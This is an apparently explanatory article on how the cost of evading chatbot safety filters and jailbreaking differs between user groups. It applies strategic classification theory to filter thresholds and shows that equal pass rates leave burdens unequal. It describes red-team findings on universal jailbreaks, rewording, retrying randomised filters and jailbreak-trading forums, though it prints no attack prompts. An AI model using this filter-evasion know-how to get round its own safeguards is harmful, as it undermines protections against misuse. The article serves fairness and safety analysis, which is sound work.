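# Jailbreak and filter-evasion costs across user groups, and whether equal selection rates equalise them

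## What a safety filter does, and what it costs to get past one

Companies that offer AI chatbots add safeguards against misuse, which some users try to evade. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help it should refuse. The evasion cost is the money, queries, time or skill a person needs to turn a blocked request into one that passes. Evasion costs differ between groups of users, but a user's language predicts them less reliably than early studies suggested. Equal selection rates do not equalise these costs, because a filter can let through the same share of messages from two groups and still be far easier for one group to evade.

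That last result comes from strategic classification, the study of classifiers whose subjects know the rule and spend money or effort changing their inputs to get a better decision. Researchers in this field have mostly had loans and college admissions in mind, where a person who adjusts an application usually wants something legitimate. Some people who adjust a message to a chatbot want help with a weapon, so the theory only partly applies to safety filters.

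### Two layers, a score and a threshold

Commercial chatbots usually have two layers of defence. The model itself is trained to decline certain requests, and its refusal looks like any other reply. The second layer is a safety classifier, or filter, which is a separate model that checks the message, the reply or both and either passes or blocks them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the company's classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect requests for restricted biology help. When one detects such a request, the system switches from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5, a model with weaker biology skills, so a "blocked" user may get a worse answer instead of none.

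OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes the same two layers. OpenAI trains the biology refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same input. The card's main jailbreak tests attack the model with the production classifiers switched off, and OpenAI says that they measure only one layer. Jailbreaking the full product should take at least as much effort as jailbreaking the bare model, because the same request has to get past both layers. But an honest user's harmless question is blocked if either layer wrongly rejects it.

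*SelfGrader* (2026), a paper on jailbreak detection, describes the usual rule, which is to compute a score for the query and block it if the score exceeds a threshold. In an example from *Moderation*, OpenAI's developer guide to its free filtering tool, a frame from a war film gets 0.86 for violence on a scale from 0 to 1, and the tool flags it. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, so two applications can use the same tool and block different messages.

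Engineers often set the threshold according to how many refusals they will tolerate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic paper, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set theirs so that the filter refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. In a later version, a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a more accurate classifier, which decides what to refuse. Their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. Targets like these fix the overall refusal rate but don't determine which users are refused.

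### Pass rates, false flags and misses

The selection rate, or pass rate, is the share of a group's messages that the filter lets through. A false flag is a harmless message that the filter blocks, and a miss is a harmful message that it passes. The table gives hypothetical counts for two groups that send 1,000 messages each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, passed | 880 | 875 |
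| Harmless, blocked (false flags) | 20 | 75 |
| Harmful, blocked | 80 | 25 |
| Harmful, passed (misses) | 20 | 25 |
| Pass rate, all messages | 90% | 90% |
| Pass rate, harmful messages only | 20% | 50% |

Selection-rate parity requires equal pass rates across groups. This filter satisfies it over all messages but fails it among harmful messages, where 20% of group A's get through and 50% of group B's do. Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, cover both versions with one definition of selection rate, the share selected among those who meet a stated condition. But meeting one version can mean failing the other. Suppose engineers tune the filter until only 10 of group B's 50 harmful messages pass, which matches group A's 20%. The filter now blocks 15 more of group B's messages, so the group's overall pass rate drops to 88.5% and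 no longer equals group A's.

The engineers could restore it by releasing 15 of the harmless messages they had blocked. Both parities would then hold, but the filter would still block 6.3% of group B's harmless messages, compared with 2.2% of group A's, because the two groups send different proportions of harmful messages. Whoever runs a filter can count what it blocks but seldom knows for certain which messages were harmful, so the easiest parity to check is also the least informative about misuse.

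### Paying to pass

Nothing in the table allows for people who try again. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, model this as a game with a fixed order of play. The institution publishes its classifier, people look at it, and each person then decides whether to change what the classifier will see. Write *x* for the original input, *x′* for the changed one and *c*(*x*, *x′*) for the cost of the change. Let *f*(*x′*) be 1 if the changed input passes and 0 if it does not, so that the gain from passing counts as 1. The person's payoff is

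*f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*).

A blocked user edits their request only if the edit will get it past the filter and costs less than getting past is worth to them.

Evasion can cost one person more than another because they start further from the threshold or because a step of the same size costs them more. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) applies the model to social media, where a filter scores each post for harmfulness and removes those above a cut-off. Each user has a personal cost rate, and an edit costs that rate times the square of the distance the post moves. Hu and colleagues assume that any given change costs a member of the disadvantaged group at least as much as it costs a member of the advantaged one. By "cost" they mean everything that bears on the effort, including money. For a chatbot user, that could include fluency in English, spare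 time or some knowledge of how filters work.

The model assumes that people can see the rule, an assumption that fits chatbots poorly. Companies keep the details of their filters private, and a user mostly learns whether a particular attempt got through. Finding the threshold is therefore part of the evasion cost, and it is probably hardest for people with little skill.

A group's burden is its average evasion cost under a given filter, counting those who pass at once as zero. The burden gap is the difference between two groups' burdens. The filter in the table blocks 100 of the 1,000 messages in each group. If rewording a blocked message until it passes takes 2 minutes in group A and 20 in group B, the burden is 0.2 minutes for group A and 2 minutes for group B, a gap of 1.8 minutes despite identical pass rates. Keswani and Celis prove more generally that equal pass rates determine how many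 people fall below the threshold, but not how far below it they are.

In the formulas that Keswani and Celis derive, the average includes the cost of reaching the threshold for everyone the classifier turned down, even people who would never try. If it included only the costs people actually incur, a filter so strict that everyone gave up would appear to impose no burden.

Real filters with the same pass rate can also take different amounts of work to evade. Cunningham and colleagues compared two filter designs, both set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and paid testers to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across most requests in a domain. Testers found four attacks on the older design that drew out answers to all eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. These took an average of 27 hours' work. They found only one such attack on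 the newer design, after 100 hours. The ratio is rough because the hours are self-reported and the second figure rests on a single attack, but the refusal rate could not have predicted the difference, since it was the same for both designs.

### Three meanings of "group"

So far "group" has meant any set of people with a label. In work on AI filters, the word has at least three meanings, and results about one kind of group do not transfer to the others.

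"User group" can refer to who the user is, as far as the company knows or the user has stated. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk and a looser configuration to users it has vetted, so two people who send the same words may get different decisions. The term can also refer to how the user writes, including their language, dialect and spelling. A filter without account information can still react to these because they are present in the text. Finally, it can refer to the people the message is about, whether or not the user is one of them. For example, a message about Latinos may come from a user who is not Latino.

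Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, separated the first two meanings in an experiment on two openly available models. The models refused more often when the prompt said the user was Black. When the prompt left identity out and was written in African American Vernacular English or Singlish, refusals fell to almost zero. Pooling the two kinds of prompt under "Black users" could have hidden both effects by averaging them. The experiment tested the models' own refusals, with no separate filter, and the tasks were sentence openings taken from Wikipedia, so the results are far more relevant to ordinary users than to attackers.

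The third meaning is easy to mistake for the first. Under the heading "Fairness and Bias", OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), a fact sheet for the filtering tool described above, describes an exercise to reduce bias. OpenAI trained the filter on generated insults of the form "so-and-so is selfish", filling the gap with either a demographic group or an object such as a black blanket. The exercise varies the target of the insult but not the writer, so developers can't take it as evidence that the tool treats Latino users' own messages fairly. The sheet's only sentence on how people write reports better accuracy across forty languages but gives no figure for any of them.

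Theorists also shift between groups of people and kinds of content. Keswani and Celis give the example of Black activists whose posts platforms suppress because the posts mention race-associated terms. The activists bear the cost, but the filter is reacting to the words, so a white user who posted the same words would presumably be blocked too. Lowering the cost for the activists would mean changing how the filter handles those words, whoever writes them.

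### The attacker and the honest user

Both attackers and honest users try to get past safety filters. Attackers want help that the filter exists to prevent, while honest users have had a harmless request blocked by mistake. A good filter makes evasion hard for attackers and easy for honest users. The theory allows for this distinction, since evasion costs can be averaged over harmful messages alone or harmless ones alone, but a single burden figure for a whole group mixes the two.

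In lending, easy manipulation can be a good thing. Keswani and Celis describe two people with the same income, card debt and credit limit who each receive a $1,200 stimulus cheque. One puts all of it towards the debt, and the other puts in half and saves the rest. The first ends up with the better credit score, though both are about equally likely to repay a loan. If a lender turns the second person down because of the score, moving $600 from savings to the card remedies a bad decision, and a fair system would make that remedy available to everyone. The activists who swap words or post screenshots are in a similar position, because their posts are inoffensive both before and after the edit.

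A misuse filter relies on the wording of a request, which anyone can change. If a small rephrasing gets a nurse's question about a toxin past the filter, the same rephrasing may work for a poisoner. Anthropic makes this point about biology, where sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Ahmadi and colleagues' social-media model treats rephrasing more favourably than is warranted for chatbots. It counts it as beneficial when a user edits an offending post until it complies, which is reasonable if the harm lies in the post, because a milder post does less harm. With a chatbot, the harm lies mainly in the answer, and a polite request can draw out the same answer as a crude one.

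Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but it could not tell them apart from people seeking to misuse the model, and it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Under the narrower filter that followed, Anthropic still deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely benign, as a safety margin. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests set off the filter and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related handovers to a weaker model by about 85% in its own testing. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

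OpenAI's figures show a move in the other direction, towards stricter refusals. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested whether OpenAI's safeguards refuse dangerous biology requests and allow benign ones. The share of requests answered despite SecureBio having marked them for refusal fell from 33.8% with the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 17.1% with GPT-6 Astra, while the share of benign requests refused rose from 1% to 4.7%. OpenAI says it wants attackers to have to spend "considerable time and effort" to find a universal jailbreak, but these percentages do not measure how much time or effort attackers or benign users would need.

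Both companies also try to distinguish harmless users from those seeking to misuse the model by asking who the user is. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted security specialists and life scientists. For those who qualify, the effort of applying replaces the burden of a wrongful block. At launch, only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, so a biologist elsewhere with the same harmless question could not yet get past the filter this way.

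## What the best single filter looks like when some groups evade more cheaply

Most chatbot users are never vetted, so one filter has to judge all their messages by the same rule. Hu and colleagues asked which rule makes the fewest mistakes when one group can edit its inputs more easily than another. They found that every sensible rule errs in favour of the group that edits more easily. It lets through unqualified members of that group or blocks qualified members of the other, and usually does both.

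The running example is university admission. Taking preparation courses and retaking the test raise a student's SAT score without preparing them better for college, and richer families can more easily afford both. With a chatbot, the equivalent is rewording a message so that it gets past the filter while the user's intent stays the same.

### The game

Each person starts with a score between 0 and 1, where higher is better, and is qualified if that score reaches a true cut-off. For a filter, the score measures how harmless a message is, the reverse of the violence score in OpenAI's guide. The filter's owner publishes a threshold, and each person then decides whether raising their score is worth the effort. The owner wants to pass exactly those messages whose original scores reached the true cut-off, but sees only the final scores.

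Groups A and B differ in what an edit costs. Write *a*(*x*, *x′*) for the cost to a member of A of moving from score *x* to score *x′*, and *b*(*x*, *x′*) for the cost to a member of B. The cost condition is

*a*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *b*(*x*, *x′*) for every *x′* ≥ *x*.

No upward edit is cheaper for B than for A. The owner knows both groups' costs and how their scores are spread, but has to set one threshold for everybody, since institutions can seldom apply openly different rules to different groups, least of all to legally protected ones. (Separate thresholds that equalised pass rates could still leave B with higher costs, as Keswani and Celis prove.)

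### A perfect threshold for each group

Suppose a message is harmless if its original score is at least 0.5, and passing is worth 1 to its author. Raising a score by one unit costs members of A 4 and members of B 10. Nobody will accept a cost above 1 to gain 1, so members of A will raise a score by at most 0.25 and members of B by at most 0.10.

If A were the only group, the owner would set the threshold at 0.75. Only messages that start at 0.5 or higher can reach it, so after the edits the filter passes all of A's harmless messages and none of its harmful ones. For B alone, the threshold would be 0.60 by the same reasoning. In general, a group's perfect threshold is the highest score that someone who starts at the cut-off can reach at a cost of 1. Under the cost condition, B's perfect threshold is never higher than A's.

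With both groups present, the best threshold must lie between 0.60 and 0.75, however the owner weighs letting in harmful messages against blocking harmless ones. At 0.60 the filter passes every harmless message from either group, so lowering the threshold could only let in more harmful ones. At 0.75 it stops every harmful message, so raising the threshold could only block more harmless ones.

Any threshold inside that range misclassifies some messages from at least one group. At 0.65, members of A can raise a score of 0.40 to the threshold, so their harmful messages from 0.40 to 0.50 get through. Members of B can reach it only from 0.55, so the filter blocks their harmless messages from 0.50 to 0.55. If both groups' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the filter passes 60% of A's messages and 45% of B's, although half of each group's messages are harmless. Throughout the range, the filter's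 only errors are passing harmful messages from A and blocking harmless ones from B.

In admissions, these errors add to an advantage that A already had. With a misuse filter, A's unearned passes are also a safety failure, because they let through the harmful messages the filter exists to stop.

### Why moving the threshold only trades one error for the other

For a threshold *t* between 0.60 and 0.75, A's misses cover a score range of width 0.75 − *t* and B's false flags cover one of width *t* − 0.60, so the two widths always add up to 0.15. If the groups send equal numbers of messages and their scores are evenly spread, then raising the threshold removes as many misses from A as it adds false flags to B. The filter then misjudges 7.5% of all messages at any threshold in this range, and an owner who minds both errors equally has no reason to prefer one threshold to another.

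Any imbalance breaks the tie and moves the best threshold to one end of its range. An owner who considers misses worse than false flags, as a company guarding against weapons misuse presumably does, will choose 0.75. The filter then blocks B's harmless messages between 0.50 and 0.65. The best threshold is also 0.75 if B sends fewer messages than A, because mistakes about B then count for less in the total. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which the smaller group gets less accurate decisions than the majority, whether its editing costs are higher or lower.

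The best threshold also depends on how the cost of a step changes along the scale. Hu and colleagues vary this while keeping the scores evenly spread and A's costs a fixed fraction of B's. The threshold with the fewest errors is the one that classifies B perfectly if steps cost less as the score rises, and the one that classifies A perfectly if they cost more. Rewording a prompt could plausibly follow the second pattern, since deleting an alarming word is easy and disguising the last trace of a purpose is harder, but that is a guess about people's effort and not a result of the model.

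### What accuracy costs honest users

Even a perfect threshold burdens honest people. With the filter at 0.75, a harmless message from A that starts at 0.60 passes only if its sender bears a burden of 0.6, more than half of what passing is worth. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) focuses on this burden. Its "social burden" is the average over only the people who deserve to pass, which for a filter means people who send harmless messages.

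They prove, for a broad class of cost functions, that this burden never falls as the threshold rises. They also consider the filter that would be most accurate if nobody edited anything. Any filter that is more accurate than this one when people do edit imposes a larger burden. The table applies their measure to the example, again with equal numbers of messages and evenly spread scores. Burdens are in units of the value of passing.

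| Threshold | Harmful messages that pass | Harmless messages blocked | Share of all messages misjudged | Burden on A | Burden on B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | A: 0.25–0.50; B: 0.40–0.50 | none | 17.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | A: 0.35–0.50 | none | 7.5% | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.65 | A: 0.40–0.50 | B: 0.50–0.55 | 7.5% | 0.09 | 0.225 | 0.135 |
| 0.75 | none | B: 0.50–0.65 | 7.5% | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

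Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 cuts the number of errors by more than half for a fairly small burden. Raising it from 0.60 to 0.75 leaves the number of errors unchanged and multiplies each group's burden by more than six. An owner who weighed both kinds of error equally and cared at all about honest users' effort would choose 0.60. An owner mainly worried about misuse would still choose 0.75, because all the errors at that threshold are false flags.

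The gap column follows a rule that Milli and colleagues prove for any single threshold. Suppose the two groups' deserving members have the same spread of scores, and every edit costs B a fixed multiple κ of what it costs A. Each member of B then pays κ times what a member of A with the same score would pay, so B's average is κ times A's, and

gap = (κ − 1) × A's burden.

Here κ is 10/4, or 2.5, and in every row the gap is 1.5 times the burden on A. Since A's burden cannot fall as the threshold rises, the gap cannot shrink either. Making a filter stricter to resist evasion therefore burdens honest members of B more than honest members of A, even when the two groups write equally harmless messages.

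A gap also opens when edits cost both groups the same but B's deserving members tend to start with lower scores. The gap then grows with the threshold if the cost function meets a further condition, which linear costs do. Milli and colleagues illustrate this with grammatical errors in job applications. Careless applicants and careful non-native speakers both make these errors, so a score that penalises the errors ranks the careful non-native speakers too low. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, they found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. The scores were real, but the cost of raising them was assumed to be constant per point, so the computed gaps illustrate the theorem and do not measure borrowers' actual costs.

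The finding that the gap keeps growing depends on counting the full effort of reaching the threshold even for people who give up. Milli and colleagues also considered a measure based on what people actually gain and the effort they actually make, under which nobody can lose more than the value of passing. B still never does better than A on that measure, but the gap need not grow as the threshold rises. If a filter is so strict that nearly everyone in both groups gives up, both groups lose about the same amount.

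### When cheaper edits leave both groups worse off

Hu and colleagues show that making editing easier for B, an obvious remedy, can end up benefiting only the filter's owner. A chatbot company could make editing easier by, for example, explaining why it blocked a message or suggesting a wording that would pass.

Suppose the owner in the example starts with a threshold of 0.60, and a subsidy halves B's cost from 10 per unit to 5. Members of B can now raise a score by 0.20, so at 0.60 their harmful messages that start between 0.40 and 0.50 would also get through. This gives the owner a reason to raise the threshold. B's perfect threshold is now 0.70. If the owner moves there, the filter misjudges 2.5% of messages, down from 7.5% before the subsidy. All the remaining errors are harmful messages from A that start between 0.45 and 0.50.

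The change makes users in both groups worse off. The burden on B's honest members doubles from 0.10 to 0.20 despite the subsidy, and the burden on A's rises from 0.04 to 0.16. A harmless message from B that starts at 0.55 used to cost its author 0.5 and now costs 0.75. One that starts at 0.65 used to pass at no cost and now costs 0.25. No one in either group has a lower cost than before, and no one who was blocked before now gets through.

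In the examples from Hu and colleagues, the owner also pays for the subsidy. In one, the owner covers about 44% of B's costs and raises the threshold from roughly 0.40 to 0.55. The new filter rejects some qualified members of B, although the old one had classified everyone in the group correctly. Those who still get in by editing spend more than they did without the subsidy. In another example, the owner counts wrongful exclusion as twice as bad as wrongful admission, and B is still no better off. The harm is slight because the subsidy covers less than 1% of B's costs and the threshold barely moves.

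These examples prove that a subsidy can backfire, but they don't show that it usually does. Hu and colleagues point out that a classifier's owner can avoid the problem by continuing to classify people as before. That may be reasonable to ask of a lender or a university, but a misuse filter that kept its threshold at 0.60 would let through B's newly evasive harmful messages.

### Where jailbreaking departs from the model

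The example gave everyone the same prize for passing. Prizes that differ between groups are easy to handle, because valuing passing twice as much has the same effect as facing half the cost, and Hu and colleagues fold such differences into the cost. Differences within a group are harder for a misuse filter to handle. Suppose an attacker in B values passing at 4, while an honest member of B still values it at 1. At a cost of 10 per unit of score, the attacker can raise a score by 0.40 and the honest user by only 0.10. A threshold would have to be 0.90 to stop every such attacker, but it would then block the honest user's harmless messages from 0.50 to 0.80, so no threshold is perfect even for B alone. At 0.65, B's attackers get harmful messages through from 0.25 upwards, so the filter's errors on B are no longer only false flags.

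The model also assumes that the filter's owner knows what edits cost. If A's true cost were 2 per unit instead of 4, perhaps because someone had written a tool that rewords prompts, the "perfect" threshold of 0.75 would pass A's harmful messages from 0.25 upwards. In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) study filters that weigh several features at once. They prove that for any error in the assumed relative costs, however small, there is a population on which a filter that looks perfect does no better than guessing. They construct that population as a worst case, so the theorem rules out a general guarantee but does not show that such filters fail in practice. *Strategic Classification* (2015) reported tests in which a filter built on a wrong cost function still beat a standard classifier that ignored gaming.

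How easily people can evade a filter also varies from person to person. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (Shao, Blum and Montasser, 2023) studies a filter owner who does not know how far each person can change their features and has to learn from successive encounters. For some kinds of edit, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of rules under consideration, even if the owner sees each person's features both before and after the change. A chatbot company usually has less information than that, because it does not see the first version of a request that a user rewords before sending.

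Some users may also know more about a hidden threshold than others. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's recommendations. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (2021) models people who estimate a hidden rule from their peers' experiences, so members of different groups form different estimates. A user in a forum where people trade jailbreaks would have a similar advantage over a user outside it.

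Hiding the scoring rule may protect or harm the group with higher costs. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) models two groups with different costs and a blurred view of the rule. If people take the blurred view at face value, the disparity between the groups can grow without limit as the blur increases, and the group with lower costs may suffer more. If people allow for the blur, the disparity stays bounded and is often smallest when the rule is partly visible. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error from secrecy, and gives a condition under which publishing the rule is more accurate than hiding it. That result concerns settings such as credit scoring. A company worried about weapons misuse would also have to consider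 what attackers could do with a published rule.

A filter can also discourage edits by deciding partly at random. Braverman and Garg consider filters whose probability of passing a message rises gradually with its score, so that a small edit gains too little to be worth making. This arrangement is unstable, because once people stop editing, the filter's owner does better by returning to a sharp threshold. They therefore suggest making the scores noisier, and construct cases where noise makes decisions equally accurate for two groups that differ in how easily they can edit, and even raises overall accuracy. But their model gives each person only one decision, whereas a chatbot user can send the same message again. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of passing, at least one of three attempts will pass about two times in three.

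Group membership is also fixed in the game, but an attacker can write in whichever language or dialect gets past the filter most easily.

The hardest assumption to carry over to prompts is that a message has a single score and that raising it further always costs more. Hu and colleagues extend their main result to many features at once, provided costs are linear. People then change whichever feature raises the score most per unit of cost, and the errors still favour A. But a prompt can't be split into features that each have a set cost. Changing one word may move its score a lot, while rewriting a whole paragraph may hardly move it.

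Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, apply the model to jailbreaks using embeddings, the lists of numbers by which language models represent a text's meaning. Their filter is a flat boundary in the space of embeddings. Attackers respond by shifting their prompts, at a cost that grows with the distance moved, and the owner retrains the filter on the shifted prompts. In a simulation, the filter and the prompts settled into a stable pattern after several rounds. All the attackers share one cost function, so the simulation cannot reveal differences between groups, and Zhu and Han describe real adversaries as varied and largely unknown. The printed formula for the attacker's gain also appears to have the wrong sign, since it rewards moving a harmful prompt deeper into the blocked region. Even with the sign corrected, distance between embeddings would be a doubtful measure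 of effort, because a person has to find words that produce the right embedding while keeping the request the same.

With a universal jailbreak, the effort needed to evade the filter no longer depends on distance. Finding one took Anthropic's testers many hours, but someone who copies it needs almost no effort, however low their message's original score and whichever group they belong to.

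## Why equal selection rates leave evasion costs unequal

Under a single threshold, the group with the higher cost per edit bears the larger burden. Keswani and Celis proved that requiring equal pass rates, with a separate threshold for each group if necessary, can still leave the groups' burdens far apart. The proof takes only a few lines if every point of score costs the same to gain.

### How many messages fall short, and by how much

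Call the groups 0 and 1. For group 0, let *P*₀ be the share of messages that the filter blocks, *d*₀ the average distance in points from those blocked messages to the threshold, and *a*₀ the cost of raising a score by one point. Define *P*₁, *d*₁ and *a*₁ in the same way for group 1. A blocked message costs its distance times the price of a point, so group 0's burden is *P*₀*a*₀*d*₀ and the burden gap is

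*P*₀*a*₀*d*₀ − *P*₁*a*₁*d*₁.

If the pass rates are equal, the blocked shares are equal too. Writing *P* for the common share gives

gap = *P*(*a*₀*d*₀ − *a*₁*d*₁).

Parity puts no condition on the prices or the distances, so the bracket can take almost any value.

Suppose a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests from each group. Group 0's blocked requests fall 20 points short of the threshold on average and group 1's fall 5 points short, and each point takes a minute of rewording. The average burden per harmful request is then 0.9 × 20 = 18 minutes for group 0 and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 minutes for group 1, a gap of 13.5 minutes. An auditor who sent each request once would find the same block rate for both groups, although attackers in group 1 need only a quarter as much rewording as those in group 0.

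The gap would vanish only by coincidence, for example if each point took group 1 four times as long as group 0, making group 1's burden 0.9 × 4 × 5 = 18 minutes as well. If engineers then retrained the filter and group 1's average distance rose from 5 points to 6, its burden would exceed group 0's by 3.6 minutes, with both pass rates still at 10%.

The proof by Keswani and Celis can also be read geometrically, using a curve that shows the share of a group's messages scoring below each possible score. The curve's height at the threshold is the blocked share. If raising a message's score by one point costs 1, the burden is the area under the curve to the left of the threshold. Parity makes the two groups' curves equally high at the threshold, but the areas under them can still be very different.

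The curves also show that when each group has its own threshold, a group's burden depends on how widely its scores are spread but not on their average, because the separate thresholds compensate for differences in average score. Suppose both groups' scores are normally distributed and each threshold is set to block 90%. Each group's burden is then about 1.33 times its standard deviation, so a group with a standard deviation of 20 points bears a burden of 26.6, and a group with a standard deviation of 10 bears half that.

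Keswani and Celis simulated this case with 500 people per group, making group 0's standard deviation twice group 1's. The burden gap grew as they increased both standard deviations. Their stated limit on the difference in pass rates, 0.4, is too loose to count as parity, but the formula predicts the same growth under exact parity.

Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025) arrived at the same product of blocked share and average cost in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, but they started from average cost. They study recourse, the steps a person can take to reverse an unfavourable decision. Researchers in that field often compare the average cost among those turned down, which leaves out how many people were turned down. Suppose a classifier rejects 100 people from one group and 1,000 from an equally large one, and reversal costs each of them the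 same. The usual measure shows no disparity, even though the second group bears ten times the total cost.

### When some points cost more than others

It is doubtful that every point has the same evasion cost for prompts. Keswani and Celis also proved bounds that require only the lowest and highest cost of a point. The gap is at most what it would be if group 0 faced the highest cost for every point and group 1 the lowest, and at least what it would be if the reverse held.

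In the example, the blocked share times the average distance is 18 for group 0 and 4.5 for group 1. If every point takes between 1 and 2 minutes, group 0's burden exceeds group 1's by at least 18 − 9 = 9 minutes and at most 36 − 4.5 = 31.5 minutes, so group 0 is certainly worse off. If a point can take from 1 to 5 minutes, the bounds on the difference are −4.5 and 85.5 minutes, and either group could be worse off. A second theorem allows each group its own range of minutes per point. When each group's range is a single value, the two bounds are equal and match the simple formula.

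The bounds are least useful when the last few points before the threshold cost almost nothing, as with the squared costs in the social-media model by Ahmadi and colleagues. The lowest cost per point is then zero, so the bounds can never show which group bears the larger burden. The burdens are still easy to compute. If every blocked request were 20 points short in group 0 and 5 points short in group 1, squared costs would make group 0's burden 16 times group 1's, instead of four times.

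Keswani and Celis obtain an exact formula for a filter that adds up several weighted features, provided costs are linear. A group's cost per point is then its cost of gaining a point through the feature where that cost is lowest. Two groups can face different costs per point simply because only one of them has access to a low-cost way to raise the score.

### Parity among harmful requests only

A company worried about misuse might require equal pass rates across groups only for harmful requests. The derivation still holds, because it works for an average over any set of messages. Keswani and Celis state their theorems for any such subset. The formula gives the gap between the two groups' attackers when restricted to harmful requests, and the gap between their honest users when restricted to harmless ones.

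The next table extends the example to both kinds of message, assuming that 10% of each group's messages are harmful and that a point still takes a minute.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 90% | 90% |
| Their average distance | 20 points | 5 points |
| Burden on attackers | 18 min | 4.5 min |
| Harmless messages blocked | 2% | 2% |
| Their average distance | 2 points | 4 points |
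| Burden on honest users | 0.04 min | 0.08 min |
| All messages blocked | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Burden on the whole group | 1.84 min | 0.52 min |

This filter satisfies parity among harmful requests, among harmless ones and over all messages. Attackers in group 1 still have an easier task than those in group 0, and honest users in group 1 bear twice the burden of those in group 0. The whole-group burden doesn't show this second problem, because group 1's attackers get through so easily that the group as a whole looks well treated.

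### Tests on credit scores and incomes

Keswani and Celis tested their results on two datasets, neither of which concerns AI filters. For the first, they drew about 116,000 credit scores for white Americans and 16,000 for Black Americans from the FICO distributions. The scores run up to 100, and they set the cost of raising a score at 1 per point. They then tried every pair of whole-number thresholds from 1 to 100, one for each group. Among the pairs with nearly equal pass rates, the burden gap ranged from −12 to 30 points. A positive gap means Black people bear the larger burden.

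That range includes thresholds no lender would use. If both thresholds are close to 100, hardly anyone in either group passes, so the pass rates are almost equal and the gap is roughly the difference between the groups' average scores. The range shows that parity permits very different gaps, but it is a poor guide to the gap a working lender would produce. When both groups faced the same threshold, the gap never favoured Black people, and white people passed more often.

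The second dataset, a newer version of the Adult income data, covers about 251,000 Californians surveyed in 2019. The classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Keswani and Celis let people change their working hours, their occupation and their class of worker (the type of employer, for example), at costs of 1, 10 and 100 per unit. They assigned Black people double these costs.

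Without a fairness constraint, the classifier passed Black people 11 percentage points less often than white people, and the burden gap was 2.23. Requiring equal pass rates cut the gap to 1.12. Directly constraining the burden gap cut it to 0.04, with an accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.84 for the unconstrained classifier. But this classifier passed Black people 24 percentage points more often than white people.

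Part of the gap comes from setting Black people's costs at twice white people's. At equal pass rates, their burden would be twice as large even if both groups fell equally far short of passing. The experiment shows that equal pass rates do not remove such a disadvantage, but the figure of 1.12 depends on made-up costs.

Parity can also make burdens much worse. Barrainkua and colleagues used the older Adult data, from the 1994 US census, and adjusted a trained classifier's decisions so that men and women who actually had high incomes passed at the same rate. They estimated each person's cost with an algorithm that searches outwards from their data until it finds a version that passes. The burden gap rose from 0.54 to 13.98, and the burden on the worse-off group rose from 4.73 to 24.46. Both groups' acceptance rates rounded to zero, so the classifier reached parity by rejecting almost everyone.

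These figures varied widely across ten random splits of the data, and the gap rose only from 0.04 to 0.33 with a different search algorithm. Barrainkua and colleagues did better by retraining the classifier with extra weight on deserving people whose rejections were hard to reverse. In the test with the largest increase, this reduced the worse-off group's burden to 2.59 and the gap to 0.33, without using anyone's sex in training.

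### A sign error in the printed constraint

To train a classifier with a small burden gap, Keswani and Celis turn their bound into a constraint. The version they print for the credit data has the wrong sign on one term. Let *H* be group 0's pass rate minus group 1's, so that *P*₁ = *P*₀ + *H*. Write *τ*₀ and *τ*₁ for the thresholds, and *E*₀ and *E*₁ for each group's blocked share times the average score of its blocked members. At a cost of 1 per point, group 0's burden is *τ*₀*P*₀ − *E*₀ and group 1's is *τ*₁*P*₁ − *E*₁. Subtracting the second from the first and replacing *P*₁ gives

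gap = −*τ*₁*H* − (*τ*₁ − *τ*₀)*P*₀ + *E*₁ − *E*₀.

The printed constraint has +*τ*₁*H*, but the sign should be minus, because raising *H* while *P*₀ stays the same means blocking more of group 1, which adds to group 1's burden and narrows the gap. Keswani and Celis also give the slope of the cost as 1 at this point, but their theorem requires −1 because the remaining cost falls as a person's starting score rises.

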